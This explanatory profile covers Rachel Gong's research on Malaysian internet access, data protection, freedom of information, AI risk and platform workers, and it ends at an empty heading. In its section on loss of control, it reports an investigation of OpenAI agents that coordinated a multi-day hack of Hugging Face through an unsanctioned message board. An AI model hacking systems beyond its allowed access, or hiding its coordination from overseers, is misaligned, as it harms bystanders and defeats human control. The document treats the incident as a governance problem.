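# Rachel Gong on digital policy and AI governance for Malaysia and ASEAN

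## Who is Rachel Gong, and what did her research on internet access in Malaysia find?

Rachel Gong is a sociologist who studies how digital technologies affect society. She often asks who benefits when a country moves its schools, jobs and public services online. She graduated from Princeton and earned her doctorate in sociology at Stanford. She leads research on digital policy at Khazanah Research Institute (KRI), a think tank in Kuala Lumpur, where she founded the research track on digital technologies. She has since published on internet access, data governance, digital health records, platform work and artificial intelligence (AI). According to her KRI staff page, *Dr Rachel Gong*, she is Associate Director of Research and is now working on digital public infrastructure, the shared systems for digital identity, payments and data exchange that other services run on. She was Deputy Director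 in August 2022, when she gave the interview *How Malaysia Can Realise the Promise of Digital Transformation* to the Tech For Good Institute.

### KRI and its publications

Most of Gong's recommendations are addressed to the Malaysian government, so it matters who backs the Khazanah Research Institute (KRI). Khazanah Nasional, the country's sovereign wealth fund, established KRI in February 2014, according to the fund's *Khazanah Research Institute*. A year earlier, the fund's deputy chairman, Nor Mohamed Yakcop, had promised a think tank that would bring fresh opinion to the prime minister and the government, The Star reported in *Khazanah Research Institute to aid Government* (2013). The prime minister also chairs the fund's board, according to *Khazanah Nasional Berhad*, a profile by the IFSWF, an international forum of sovereign wealth funds. KRI calls itself an independent non-profit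 in *How We Work* and denies that political or financial interests guide its studies. The fund's closeness to government is worth keeping in mind, though it did not stop Gong from criticising a government scheme in detail in 2020 while it was still running.

KRI describes its Reports and Discussion Papers as peer-reviewed, and uses the Discussion Papers to get comments on early research. Its "Views" articles are individual reflections, and KRI states on its *Digital Divide* topic page that its commentaries do not represent its official views. Gong is therefore speaking for herself when she argues in a Views article that phone companies should offer free data.

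*#NetworkedNation* (2021), a report from Khazanah Research Institute (KRI), is the founding work of the digital track. Gong edited it and wrote it with five colleagues, revising papers that KRI had published between September 2020 and April 2021. Four of its eight chapters concern digital inclusion, the aim that everyone can get online, afford it and use it to their benefit. These chapters cover meaningful connectivity, the quality of mobile broadband, job-seeking through digital platforms, and the digitalisation of firms. The other four, on digital governance, cover open government data, personal data privacy, misinformation, and the use of AI in sentencing by courts in Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on Borneo. The contributors call their approach "society-first", meaning that a digital society needs social as well as technical remedies.

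### Three tests of connectivity

The book's first chapter began as Gong's 2020 discussion paper, *Digital Inclusion*. Researchers once used "digital divide" for the gap between people who had a computer and a connection and people who did not. Gong studies meaningful connectivity, a later idea that also covers the quality of the connection, the device, the user's skills and what the user does online. She takes the perspective of households rather than phone companies and applies three tests: access (how many people are online), affordability (what data costs them) and application (what they do online).

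Malaysia did well on internet access. Officially, 90.1% of households used the internet in 2019, up from 87% the year before, according to The Star's *Malaysian households' access to Internet rose to 90.1% end-2019* (2020). Most connected through smartphones on mobile plans. In a 2020 post for a London School of Economics (LSE) blog, Gong reported 123 mobile broadband subscriptions and 9 fixed broadband subscriptions per 100 people. The mobile figure exceeds 100 because some people have several SIM cards, but others may have none. A fixed line serves a whole household, so counting subscriptions per person makes fixed broadband look rarer than it was.

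Data was cheap in Malaysia in 2019, when one gigabyte cost 0.41% of average monthly income, according to the Alliance for Affordable Internet (A4AI), a coalition that campaigns on broadband prices. Yet Gong found that both fixed and mobile subscription rates rose with median household income. The fixed-line comparison, at least, is between states, so it cannot distinguish poor families who found the price too high from poor families who lived where no company had laid a cable.

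The third test gave a mixed result. People mainly went online to talk, socialise and watch things, though about half of users also did work-related tasks, banked or shopped. About 86% used social networks, while 60% used the internet to study. Gong found that the gap between generations was closing but the gap between men and women was widening.

### Free data in lockdown

On 18 March 2020, with schools already closed, the government confined most people to their homes under a movement control order. Nine days later, Gong published *Coping with Covid-19: Distance Learning and the Digital Divide* (2020), a Views article on what this would mean for schoolchildren. Phone companies were offering free data, but Gong thought much of it was going to the wrong people. Digi gave postpaid customers a free gigabyte a day, but gave prepaid customers extra data only when they topped up. Celcom's offer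 covered only WhatsApp, between 8am and 6pm. Postpaid customers were likely to have plenty of data already, or a fixed line at home, while prepaid customers had to ration it. Some teachers knew this and were recording lessons as five-minute audio clips. The YTL Foundation's scheme reached further, offering 40 gigabytes to every student in a public school. Gong wanted the companies to provide additional mobile data, free and without restrictions.

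On the same day, the government announced a stimulus package, PRIHATIN, under which subscribers would generally get a free gigabyte of data a day. Gong described how it had worked in the LSE post later that year. Some subscribers received the data automatically, while others had to request it. Some could use it only during office hours, which didn't help parents who worked after their children were asleep or students who did homework at night. A second package removed the limit on hours but restricted the data to approved educational, "productivity" and information sites. This excluded Facebook and YouTube, where broadcasters often carried press conferences and news. Gong objected that such limits could entrench inequality, and she asked who decides which sites count as productive.

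Internet traffic rose by 23.5% in the first week of lockdown, and average download speeds fell from 13.7 megabits per second (Mbps) in early February to 8.8 Mbps in late March. There was a case for restrictions because unlimited free video would have added to the load. Gong conceded this in her March article and said the country might have to bear the extra load together, but she did not estimate how large it would be.

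In April she widened the subject. Gong (2020), *Coping with Covid-19: Digital Policy Responses*, set out five areas for policy:

- internet infrastructure and the digital divide
- the digital economy and its platforms
- digital surveillance and contact tracing
- transparency, misinformation and open data
- cybersecurity and digital safety

Gong thought that working with an existing company such as Grab, the ride-hailing and delivery firm, would be quicker than having the state build its own system, but that a company that gained a monopoly would be hard to control later. She accepted the public health need for contact tracing but worried that the same tools could be used to track migrant workers. She asked for legal limits on data collection and for independent oversight. Reported cybercrime in March 2020 was 82.5% higher than a year earlier, but she noted that it had risen only 10% since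 February, so lockdown could not explain most of the increase. She also proposed a digital action council, on which "public interest technologists" from law, media, civil society and other fields would advise on policy.

She changed her position on devices in those three weeks. In March she thought it might be "a stretch" to buy laptops or phones for students straight away. By mid-April she argued that the country needed to buy them if necessary, especially for rural students and those in the poorest fifth of households. In an Education Ministry survey, 36.9% of students had no device, which supported her later view. The technology news site SoyaCincau (2020) also reported this figure.

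### The six proposals

Gong ended *Digital Inclusion* with six areas for policy and further research, and she gave most of her reasoning for them in articles and talks from the same years.

The first is to treat internet access as a public utility, an essential service that the state plans for everyone. This matters in Malaysia because state governments control land and can delay the building of towers and cables. The planners behind JENDELA, the 2020 national network plan, wanted infrastructure run as a utility, with blanket approval from states and local authorities to build it. Gong supported the aim but warned that such broad permission would need monitoring. The government recognised connectivity as a public utility in its speech on the 2021 budget. Her paper may have helped, but officials were already asking for the same thing.

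The second is to measure what matters to users. In the LSE post's example, the regulator, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), required mobile companies to deliver at least 1 Mbps 80% of the time, and in 2019 every company passed. The national plan at the time aimed for an average of 30 Mbps, so meeting a standard set at a thirtieth of that showed very little about service. In later work Gong asked for measures of user experience, figures broken down by gender, and access for researchers to samples of the underlying data.

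Gong's third proposal is more fixed broadband. In early 2020, fixed connections averaged 78.82 Mbps, compared with 22.52 Mbps for mobile, and family members sharing a fixed line don't each have a separate data cap. Gong also cited American research in which students with neither a home line nor a proper computer did worse at school. She acknowledged that more fixed lines might also cause congestion. The same evidence supports her fourth proposal, subsidies for devices as well as data, because a child with free data but no laptop still cannot do much schoolwork.

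Fifth, Gong wanted legal codes reformatted for digital use. She comes closest to explaining this in Gong (2022), *#NetworkedNation*, a set of slides she presented in December 2022 at the start of the government's mid-term review of its Twelfth Malaysia Plan. In them, she recommended checking that existing regulations can support digital processes, such as registering a business.

The sixth, "focusing on fundamentals first", is the most general, and Gong has made two different arguments for it. In the paper she asks policymakers to think about digital literacy, privacy, online safety and surveillance before "jumping ahead" to automation, AI and 5G, because people who cannot protect themselves online will come to more harm as the technology grows stronger. In the 2022 slides she argues that advanced technologies need good connections and skilled users to work at all. The second argument is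 easier to defend as a claim about what AI needs, but neither proves that 5G had to wait. Malaysia went ahead with 5G, and mobile service improved a great deal over the same years. Koruthu, writing as an MCMC official in *From Connectivity to Inclusion*, reports 82.7 5G subscriptions per 100 inhabitants and median mobile download speeds above 100 Mbps by early 2025. Faster mobile service does not, however, improve digital literacy or privacy.

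### Schools, adult learners and the last mile

Gong returned to the effects of lockdown in *Digital transformation, education, and adult learning in Malaysia* (Gong, Shaharudin and Tumin, 2022), a chapter she wrote with two KRI colleagues for an LSE Press book on Covid-19 in Southeast Asia. Malaysian schools lost at least 17 of their 43 teaching weeks in 2020. Gong and her colleagues estimate that about 77% of school students had too little digital access to learn effectively online from home. That is about double the ministry's figure for students without a device, but the two figures measure different things, because a child can have a phone and still lack a connection fit for a video lesson.

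The 77% is an estimate from broadband access, and the authors think it is probably too low. It does not measure how much less students learned, for which they rely on foreign studies. In one German survey, students cut their daily learning time by about half, and the weakest students cut it most. Their own evidence for Malaysia is a rough look at Google searches for learning materials, which were more common in richer places. *The USP Fund* (Gong and Mohd Ghazali, 2023) cites better evidence from the Asian Development Bank, which found that Malaysia's learning losses were the second highest in developing Asia, after Myanmar's.

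The half of the chapter on adults describes a problem that internet connections alone would not have fixed. Unemployment rose 41% in the year to September 2020, and officials urged people to retrain online. But few employers trained their staff. Participation among registered employers peaked at 25%, compared with 49% in Singapore. In 2018, fewer than 1% of the programmes under the national training fund used e-learning. The fund did not cover micro-enterprises, informal workers or the self-employed. Some skills, such as operating machinery, also need practice in person. Gong and her co-authors concluded that pushing digital skills on trainers, firms and workers who lacked the capacity for them could widen existing gaps.

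After the pandemic, Gong turned to places the market had left out. The Universal Service Provision (USP) Fund, which MCMC runs to extend telephone and internet service, had RM10.6 billion available by the end of 2021 because it kept spending less than it took in. Gong and Mohd Ghazali suggested opening it to local communities and non-profit groups. *Connecting the Last Mile* (Gong, 2023) explains why companies alone would not connect everyone. 4G covered 96% of populated areas, but laying fibre through hills and jungle to a few households costs more than it earns. Gong proposed letting villages install and manage their own networks if they wanted to, and using users' own tests of network quality to help decide where the fund's money goes.

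### What has changed since

Gong's account changed most visibly on the gender gap. In the 2020 paper she described it as widening, but in her December 2022 slides she told officials it was narrowing. Both statements can be right because they cover different years. Women's share of internet users fell between 2012 and 2018, when it stood at 41%, a figure also given in Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2020* (2020). By 2020 it had risen to 46%. However, two survey points are weak evidence of a trend, and a five-point rise in two years is large enough that sampling may have played a part.

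Newer official figures use a different measure, the percentage of each sex that goes online. *Statistics on ICT Use and Access By Individuals and Households*, from the Department of Statistics Malaysia (DOSM), puts this at 98.7% of men and 97.8% of women in 2025. The difference grew from 0.8 to 0.9 percentage points in a year, which is too small a change to be evidence that the gap has reopened. With nearly everyone online, counting users can reveal little more about gender. The remaining questions are what women can do with the connection and what device they use.

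Household internet access in Malaysia is close to universal, at 97.1% according to DOSM's *ICT Use and Access by Individuals and Households Survey Report, 2025* (2026). The remaining gap is mostly rural. 99.0% of urban households have access, compared with 90.7% of rural households, which is about the national rate in 2019.

Gong's argument has held up best on devices. By 2025, 92.6% of households had a computer, but only 65.5% of rural people used one, compared with 87.0% of urban people. Since 95.7% of rural people used the internet, at least three in ten were online without using a computer. Fixed broadband shows a similar divide. In *What Household Connectivity Gaps Mean for a Digital Future*, Gong's colleague Khoo (2024) found that about 46% of households had fixed broadband in 2022. The urban-rural gap was about 30 percentage points, compared with about 7 for mobile broadband. Khoo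 also found that spending on digital goods grew fastest among the poorest tenth of households during the pandemic, so the households least able to afford it paid for some of the progress on access.

Official figures show that more than 90% of people could do basic tasks such as copying a file or sending content in a message, but people with these skills can still fall for scams. Gong has worried more about this risk, and her 2022 slides called for public education in judging unsolicited messages and avoiding phishing. At the time, police had recorded 28,842 fraud cases in a year, 18% more than the year before.

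## How does she think personal and government data should be governed?

Gong wants tighter limits on the use of personal data and freer access to government information that isn't personal. Her work on data governance deals with data held by others, such as a ministry's database or a search engine's records, which even careful users can do little to protect. Malaysia has rewritten much of its data law since she began calling for these changes. But it has not met her most direct request, which was to apply the Personal Data Protection Act 2010 (PDPA), which covers personal data in commercial transactions, to the government.

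### Different rules for different data

Gong (2022), in *Different Policy Priorities for Different Data Types*, argued against a single policy for all data. She thought public data, which the state collects with public money, should be open by default so that researchers can use it. Companies can reasonably keep their own data to themselves and use it to improve their products. But she wanted to limit their sharing of customers' personal data, to protect privacy and prevent data monopolies.

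She separately discussed "behavioural surplus", the scholar Shoshana Zuboff's term for the data people generate as a by-product of doing something online. When someone searches for a restaurant, for example, the search company also learns the time, the type of device and the person's location. Governments had mostly left this data unregulated, and Gong wanted limits on how much of it companies collect and how long they keep it.

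These types overlap, and the article does not settle what happens when they do. A public hospital's records are public data because taxpayers fund them, and personal data because they describe patients. Behavioural surplus can also serve the public. In Gong's example, searches for school uniforms could help planners work out where children live and which families need support, so strict limits on collection would mean losing some of this benefit. She also saw both benefits and risks in "mission creep", the use of data beyond its original purpose. It can lead to useful innovations, but an algorithm that picks scholarship students by their test scores will miss anyone who never sat the test.

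### Why consent is not enough

Online services usually treat a user's acceptance of a privacy notice as permission. In *Digital Governance*, Gong and her KRI colleague Jun-E Tan (2023) objected to putting the burden of protection on individuals in this way. The article contains their submission to the consultation on the UN Global Digital Compact, a planned international agreement on digital technology. Half of the submission concerns AI and half concerns personal data.

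Gong and Tan's articles contain most of an argument against consent, though they don't set it out in full. Consent means little when refusing is impractical. They cite the reporter Kashmir Hill, who tried in 2019 to live without Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft and found daily life extremely difficult. Refusing can also cost money. Gong pointed out in 2022 that some people pay to remove tracking, so people with less money may have to give up their privacy to get online. A person who searches for a restaurant may also not know that there is anything to consent to beyond the search itself.

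Gong and Tan would rely on two principles instead, both already in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. The first is data minimisation. An organisation collects only what it needs for a purpose it has explained in advance, does not use the data for anything else, and deletes it when the purpose is over. The second is privacy by design, which means building protection into a system so that users get it without doing anything. They set three minimum conditions for technology companies:

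- the strictest privacy settings are on by default
- software works fully without personal data
- personal data does not move between systems without the user's explicit permission

Under these rules, a search company could use a person's location to find nearby restaurants, but would not need it when the person had typed in a full address. It would have to delete the location log after a fixed period and could not pass it to an advertiser without asking. Sharing would therefore still depend on consent, and people who click through privacy notices today would probably click through a request to share their data too, so the defaults and the limits on collection have to provide most of the protection.

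Malaysian law already contained part of this. The PDPA of 2010 requires that personal data not be excessive for its purpose and that companies keep it no longer than necessary. In April 2026 Malaysia added guidelines on data protection by design, impact assessment and automated decisions. Those on data protection by design are close to what Gong and Tan asked for, at least in subject. But the guidelines apply only to organisations that the PDPA covers, so they don't provide the standards Gong and Tan also wanted for personal data that governments collect, such as census, tax and health data.

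### What happens to a health record

Health records are a hard test for these principles because Gong wants more records digitised. In *Digital Health Records in Malaysia*, Gong, Mukhriz and Tan (2024) called for a national system that would hold a patient's data over a lifetime, an idea that dates from a 1997 government blueprint. The public health system serves more than 70% of the population, but in *Putting Patients First*, Mukhriz and Gong reported that only 25% of its 146 hospitals and 9% of its 1,090 clinics had gone digital by 2020.

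*Challenges Arising From Digitalising Health Records* (Tan and Mukhriz, 2023), which Gong did not co-write, explains that sharing health records spares patients expensive repeat tests and helps health officials find groups at risk of a disease. It also describes the risks. Criminals who hacked a Finnish psychotherapy centre threatened to publish individual patients' therapy transcripts unless the patients paid.

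Suppose a patient has a blood test at a public clinic in Negeri Sembilan, the state where the health ministry is piloting its new system. Under data minimisation, the clinic would record only what her treatment requires and show each member of staff only what their job requires. The pilot takes a similar approach, with separate portals and different permissions for healthcare providers, patients and administrators. Under purpose limitation, the ministry could not pass her result to an insurer.

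The other rules fit medical records less well. A medical record cannot work without personal data, and a lifetime record has to outlast any single treatment, so a rule to delete data once its purpose is over offers little guidance. Requiring explicit permission for each transfer makes sense for a patient booking a specialist appointment, but not for one who arrives unconscious at another hospital. Gong and Tan wrote their three conditions for technology companies, and their deletion rule also mentions only commercial bodies. They were much less specific about what a ministry should do.

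If the patient then moves to a private hospital, the PDPA applies to that hospital, but not to the public clinic that took her blood. According to Tan and Mukhriz, the private hospitals' code of practice requires extra consent before a hospital uses patient data for marketing. It also lets hospitals keep anonymised data indefinitely, although researchers have warned that such data may be traceable to a patient. An insurer that did this could charge her more.

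In *Prescribing Digital Integration to the Health Industry*, Gong (2024) called for specific regulations for health data and compulsory technical standards for exchanging it, such as a minimum set of data that every record must contain. She wrote that existing regulations did not specifically address health data. This slightly overstates the gap, since the PDPA already classes information about physical or mental health as sensitive and generally requires explicit consent to process it. Her point holds for public hospitals, where most patients go and the PDPA does not apply. The KRI report also recommended updated health legislation, a budget covering the system's whole life, public education about patients' access to their records, and consistent standards across public and private care. The Star's *Diagnosing what ails digital medical records* (2024) quoted KRI as saying that patients appeared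 to have little control over how others managed their data under current practice.

### Government data and the PDPA

Gong became firmer over time about the government's exemption from the PDPA. In 2022 she wrote that it "warrants a review" because MySejahtera, the Covid-19 app, was feeding contact-tracing data and medical records into a public database. In *Enhancing Data Governance in Malaysia*, Gong (2024) argued that the PDPA should apply to the public sector because the government collects so much personal data, including health and financial data. KRI published this article in June 2024 as one of its Views, so the proposals are her own.

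Gong offered two models. The Philippines' data privacy law covers government as well as business, while Singapore has a separate law, the Public Sector Governance Act, on how officials may share data. She preferred the Philippine model but would accept Singapore's if the government clearly explained the protections to the public. The choice affects who checks the government's conduct, because a single law can put ministries under the same regulator as companies.

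Parliament passed amendments to the PDPA in July 2024, and they took effect in stages between January and June 2025. Companies must now report data breaches, and many must appoint a data protection officer. Individuals gained a right to have their data moved to another provider, and the maximum fine for breaking the Act's principles rose from RM300,000 to RM1 million. These changes improve protection for customers of private companies, but the amendments kept the exemption for federal and state governments, so Malaysia did not adopt the Philippine model.

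### Sharing data between agencies

In 2023 the government proposed an "Omnibus Act" to regulate data sharing across agencies. The Economy Ministry wanted the law so that it could combine data from all agencies to make better policy, and make the Central Database Hub (PADU) the government's default database. When agencies can see only their own files, they find it hard to tell which households need help, and people have to give the same details repeatedly.

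Gong thought the plan sound in principle but had practical objections. Agencies had incompatible databases, different storage standards and their own rules, and gathering personal data together in cloud storage could increase the damage from a cyberattack. She still accepted that policy planning, public services and economic growth all need data, and wanted the same Act to enforce good practice on security and privacy. She also hoped it would make government data open by default.

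This only partly answers the government's efficiency argument. Better security lowers the risk of a leak, but it doesn't determine which agencies may look at a citizen's file, or for what reason. Gong's earlier principle of purpose limitation would be the obvious source for such a rule, but she did not apply it to PADU in the article.

The law that followed, the Data Sharing Act 2025, is narrower than the one she hoped for. It sets out how one federal agency may ask another for data and for which purposes. The agency that holds the data can refuse, and officials who disclose shared data without authority commit an offence. The Act therefore gives federal agencies the common procedure Gong asked for, with some safeguards that resemble Singapore's. But it deals with sharing inside government, so it does not open any data to the public. It also does not give people the rights over government-held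 data that the PDPA gives them over company-held data, such as the right to see and correct it.

### Freedom of information

The third law in Gong's 2024 article was a Freedom of Information (FOI) Act. Under the Official Secrets Act, each agency can decide what counts as restricted, confidential or secret. Gong wanted citizens to have a legal right to ask for government information, with exceptions for matters such as national security. She argued that this would improve accountability, citing a Thai journalist who used Thailand's Official Information Act to uncover large-scale corruption in 2000. It would also help research, since climate scientists with access to weather data could identify places prone to floods or heat waves.

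The Thai case is also a warning, because it was followed by proposals to make the law more restrictive, which Gong thought may have been meant to curb this kind of use.

Only two Malaysian states, Selangor and Penang, had freedom of information (FOI) laws at the start of 2026 (Malay Mail, 2026). The federal government had been considering one since 2018. A government committee produced a working draft between April and September 2025 (The Star, *Two Bills to be tabled next year instead*, 2025). The bill reached Parliament on 13 July 2026, and the lower house sent it to a 12-member select committee, which had three months to report and could ask for longer. It was still before the committee at the end of September, when Alhadjri reported on a public meeting about it (*No point in FOI law if it becomes 'Control of Information Bill'*, 2026). Azalina Othman Said, the law minister and the committee's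 chair, repeated the promise of a law in 2026 but said its substance mattered too.

Gong's request is close to being met on paper, but the bill's terms could still keep people from getting or using information. The Malaysian Bar, the lawyers' professional body, reviewed the bill clause by clause in *The Freedom of Information Bill Is Regressive, Misdirected and in Dire Need*. Applicants must either fit one of three listed purposes or both show a "proper and tangible interest" and prove that a public authority has prejudiced them. The bill does not define these terms. A climate researcher who wanted rainfall records could easily fail the second test because no authority has harmed her. Misusing the information could bring a fine of up to RM100,000, five years in prison or both, which might well deter journalists.

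The Bar also objected to the wide exemptions and to the absence of any duty to publish information without a request. Such a duty is the closest an FOI law comes to Gong's "open by default". Appeals would go to an ombudsman, a post that does not exist yet. Official secrets would remain protected, although Azalina had said in 2023 that an FOI law had to come with changes to the Official Secrets Act. The Bar is campaigning for a stronger law. The Centre for Law and Democracy also found that the bill fell short of international standards, according to The Star's *NGO raises concerns after findings show Malaysia's FOI Bill among lowest ranked* (2026).

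### How to keep the rules up to date

Gong ended the 2024 article with three recommendations about how Malaysia makes such laws, because technology changes faster than Parliament can legislate.

She wanted separate rules for sectors whose data needs extra protection. Lawmakers could then amend the rules on health data, for example, without reopening the general law. This suits the health record well, since a rule for emergency treatment would make little sense for a shopping site. But more laws would also add to the legal boundaries that already exist, such as the one the patient crossed when moving from a public clinic to a private hospital.

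She also asked policymakers to consult public interest technologists, the group she had wanted on a digital action council in 2020, because even governments that consult widely often overlook them. The handling of the FOI bill is somewhat encouraging, since the government said it was sending the bill to committee after hearing from stakeholders, including civil society groups, according to The Star's *FOI Bill sent for closer examination* (2026). But the government had also held consultations while drafting the bill, and still included the clauses that the Bar wants removed.

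Her last recommendation was that policymakers and their staff learn more about technology. She thought they should be as familiar with cross-border data flows and algorithmic management (the use of software to direct workers) as they are with income inequality and trade tariffs. She suggested they could learn partly from their counterparts in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which has had a framework on digital data governance since 2018.

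## Which harms from AI does she take seriously?

Gong gives most weight to harms that AI is already causing, especially at work and in public institutions. She and her KRI colleague Khoo Wei Yang listed these harms in a February 2025 article, *What AI Risks Concern Malaysia?*, which describes three types of risk: being left behind, unintended harm and malicious use. The types come from KRI's *AI Governance in Malaysia*, a report from the same year, but the advice in the article is Gong and Khoo's own.

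### Three types of risk

A country that adopts AI slowly risks being left behind. It could miss gains in productivity, science and health, and its firms could lose business to competitors abroad. Malicious use covers cyberattacks, scams and autonomous weapons, as well as some things that may be legal, such as spreading deepfakes during an election campaign. Unintended harm takes four forms:

- bias, as when an image generator asked for doctors mostly shows men because its training data did
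- technical failure, as when a self-driving Uber car killed someone in the United States in 2018
- structural effects, such as higher unemployment or lower wages after firms automate routine work
- overreliance, as when American lawyers filed briefs citing cases that ChatGPT had invented

Being left behind differs from the other risks because the harm comes from using too little AI. Avoiding it can make the other risks worse. A firm that automates its clerical work to keep up with competitors may lay off its clerks, which is the structural effect Gong and Khoo warn about. They don't say how a government should choose when reducing one risk worsens another, but they propose four steps that should help with both: clear guidelines and governance frameworks, better skills among workers and regulators, public education, and more money, people and infrastructure.

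### Superintelligence and loss of control

Gong and Khoo end by asking Malaysia to improve its readiness now, "without speculating about uncertain risks such as AI superintelligence in the future". Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities.

There is a good case for this advice. Malaysia mostly uses AI that foreign companies develop, so its government has more influence over how local employers and courts use these systems than over how the companies train them. Regulators can also learn from the evidence that present harms leave, such as crash reports and court records. The four steps would be worth taking however AI develops.

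Loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, is already a practical problem. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for the evaluator METR, examines how OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

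Gong and Khoo wrote eighteen months before METR's investigation, so classifying the hack under one of their three types is an inference from their definitions, not Gong's view. By those definitions, the hack was not malicious use, which requires a person who intends the harm. It fits better under unintended harm, and the closest of the four forms is technical failure. But their example of technical failure is a car that failed to identify what was in front of it, whereas the agents competently did something nobody had wanted them to do. Testing a system for accuracy would not catch this problem. Addressing it requires limits on what agents can reach, and people who can monitor and stop them.

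So the three types can include loss of control, perhaps as a fifth form of unintended harm. The four steps fit it less well because they mainly prepare a country for the AI it adopts, but Hugging Face was a bystander, and a Malaysian hospital or bank could be one too. A government could follow all of Gong and Khoo's advice and still have good reason to plan for agents that break into other people's computers, whether or not it has a view on superintelligence.

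### App-based drivers and societal harm

Gong has written most about structural harm, and her main case is the work of ride-hailing and delivery drivers. She and Jun-E Tan, the first author, wrote about these drivers in *The Plight of Platform Workers Under Algorithmic Management in Southeast Asia* (Tan and Gong, 2024) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. KRI published a version in August 2024 as a discussion paper, *Algorithmic Management and Societal Relations* (Tan and Gong, 2024). The study's central idea comes from Tan's earlier work and from the scholar Nathalie Smuha. The study draws on published research, surveys and journalism, and describes no fieldwork.

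Societal harm is damage that a technology does to relations and institutions rather than to an identifiable person. One Malaysian driver spent more than two and a half years in litigation to get her deactivated account back. A legal ruling could repair that individual harm, but it would not give other drivers any say in how the app assigns work or whom it removes. Tan and Gong think experts on AI governance have concentrated on injuries like hers and neglected the relations behind them.

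In algorithmic management, software does much of what a manager used to do. Grab's app matches drivers with passengers, sets the fare and monitors the journey. Drivers did well at first because platforms in the 2010s were short of drivers and competing for customers, so they subsidised both pay and fares. Later Grab absorbed Uber's business in the region, drivers became plentiful, and platforms under pressure to make a profit raised commissions and cut incentives. A company without an algorithm can also cut pay once workers have nowhere else to go, and Tan and Gong accept that it is hard to separate the effects of the software from those of business decisions.

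The software does make the rules harder to see. Drivers who don't know how the app assigns jobs stay on call for long stretches and accept unsuitable trips, hoping it will rank them higher. Some suspect it slows down their jobs when they are about to earn a bonus, but they can't check whether they're right because the platform has the data.

Tan and Gong describe three ways in which this changes how people relate to each other. One is isolation. Satisfied passengers return to the app rather than the driver, so drivers cannot easily build their own customer base. Drivers also have no shared workplace. In response, many have formed groups that help members after accidents, raise money and organise weekend trips. The researcher Fahmi Panimbang estimated that greater Jakarta had more than 5,000 such groups in early 2020, each with 10 to 100 members.

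Tan and Gong think the groups make up for isolation. This is plausible, but they don't compare app drivers with the taxi drivers who came before them, so the groups could also be evidence that app workers can form strong ties. Their argument that scattered workers struggle to act together is better supported. Drivers across the region have gone on strike by switching off their apps, with little lasting success. In a survey of 550 Thai platform workers, about half did not favour protests and strikes, though the sample also included domestic, massage and sex workers.

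It has also become less clear what platforms owe their drivers. Platforms call drivers "partners" and describe themselves as intermediaries, which lets them avoid the minimum wage, paid leave and notice of dismissal. In Malaysia, drivers who are not employees cannot form unions either. Yet many depend on a platform for all their income, and the platform decides what they may charge. Tan and Gong do not think making every driver an employee would solve this, since some prefer flexible hours and many work part-time.

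Tan and Gong also present evidence against their case here. Much work in Southeast Asia was already informal, so many drivers had no employment rights to lose. Michele Ford and Vivian Honan, who studied Gojek in Indonesia, argued that the company had unintentionally given motorcycle taxi drivers a "pseudo-employer" they could bargain with. Tan and Gong reply that drivers should not have to keep renegotiating the same terms, and that the law should record what they win. That is a good argument for legislation, but it does not show that the apps made informal drivers worse off.

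The last change is the concentration of power. In a 2021 consumer survey, 94% of Malaysian respondents named Grab as their preferred ride-hailing app, compared with 52% in Indonesia, where Gojek is strong. The survey measured preference rather than share of trips, but Cheng and Chau (2026), in *Plugging gaps in pursuit of decent work*, a paper for the think tank ISIS Malaysia, cite industry estimates that the leading platform has almost 90% of Malaysia's ride-hailing trips and around 65% of its food-delivery transactions.

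A driver who dislikes Grab's terms therefore has few alternatives. Tan and Gong add that Grab has far more information about the market than any driver, and that drivers have few people to complain to because decisions are automated. They also suggest that drivers may lose their sense of agency as they get used to accepting the app's decisions. They word this last claim cautiously, and it has the least evidence behind it.

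### Regulating the platform

Southeast Asian governments had mostly regulated drivers and vehicles, for example by requiring registration. Tan and Gong wanted them to regulate platforms and their software too, and offered two foreign models.

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since 2022, cover the systems that food delivery platforms use to manage workers. Platforms had to register their algorithms with the state, and they reported changes that gave couriers more time to deliver and let them ask for extra time. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from the companies' own reports, not from measurements of couriers' working days.

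The other model is the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which puts stricter duties on very large platforms than on small ones. Tan and Gong liked this approach because it would control the companies that affect the most workers while leaving smaller ones room to grow. But the Act is about fair competition, so a Southeast Asian version would need its own duties towards workers. Tan and Gong also wanted governments to consult drivers, who see the effects of the software first.

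### Freelancers' pay and protection

Two years later, Gong and another KRI colleague, Shazrul Ariff Suhaimi, applied the same three mechanisms to the "sharing economy", in which people share assets such as cars, rooms, time and skills, often through a platform (*AI and the Future of Work*, 2026). They gave the example of a manager who knows that an employee must leave early on Wednesdays to take a sick parent to the doctor. Scheduling software built to maximise productivity may never receive that information, or may not use it.

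They report that 51.5% of freelancers earned less than the 2024 minimum wage of RM1,500 a month, and that 41.1% had no social protection, meaning neither retirement savings with the Employees Provident Fund nor cover from the Social Security Organisation. The Star's *Freelance economy grows, workers remain vulnerable* (2026) presented the income figure as covering freelancers nationwide.

The figures almost certainly cover only graduates. Gong and Suhaimi took them from *Shifting Tides*, a 2024 KRI report on graduate employability. KRI produced the report with the Higher Education Ministry, according to SAYS's *Over 65% Of Malaysian Fresh Grads Make Less Than RM2,000 A Month*. Gong and Suhaimi discuss the findings as applying to self-employed graduates, but their summary refers to freelancers in Malaysia's sharing economy without specifying graduates. Freelancers can also include designers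 and translators who never use a gig app. The figures could therefore be too high or too low for the 1.6 million Malaysians who, Cheng and Chau estimate, earn income from gig work. They do support the narrower point that a degree does not protect freelancers from low pay.

Gong and Suhaimi make three proposals:

- better access to training
- support for workers' associations, with a voice in business and policy decisions
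- clear procedures for complaints and appeals

They criticise a government training programme that offers self-employed and gig workers up to RM4,000 but limits them to one course and accepts only diploma holders. They want it to accept degree holders too. But the programme is meant to move people into standard employment, so widening it would do little for those who want to stay freelance and earn more.

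In The Star's article, Gong said that newcomers without experience or community networks are the most vulnerable, because they take much longer to learn how their industry works and so get fewer jobs. Associations are valuable, she explained, because their experienced members can teach newcomers.

### The Gig Workers Act

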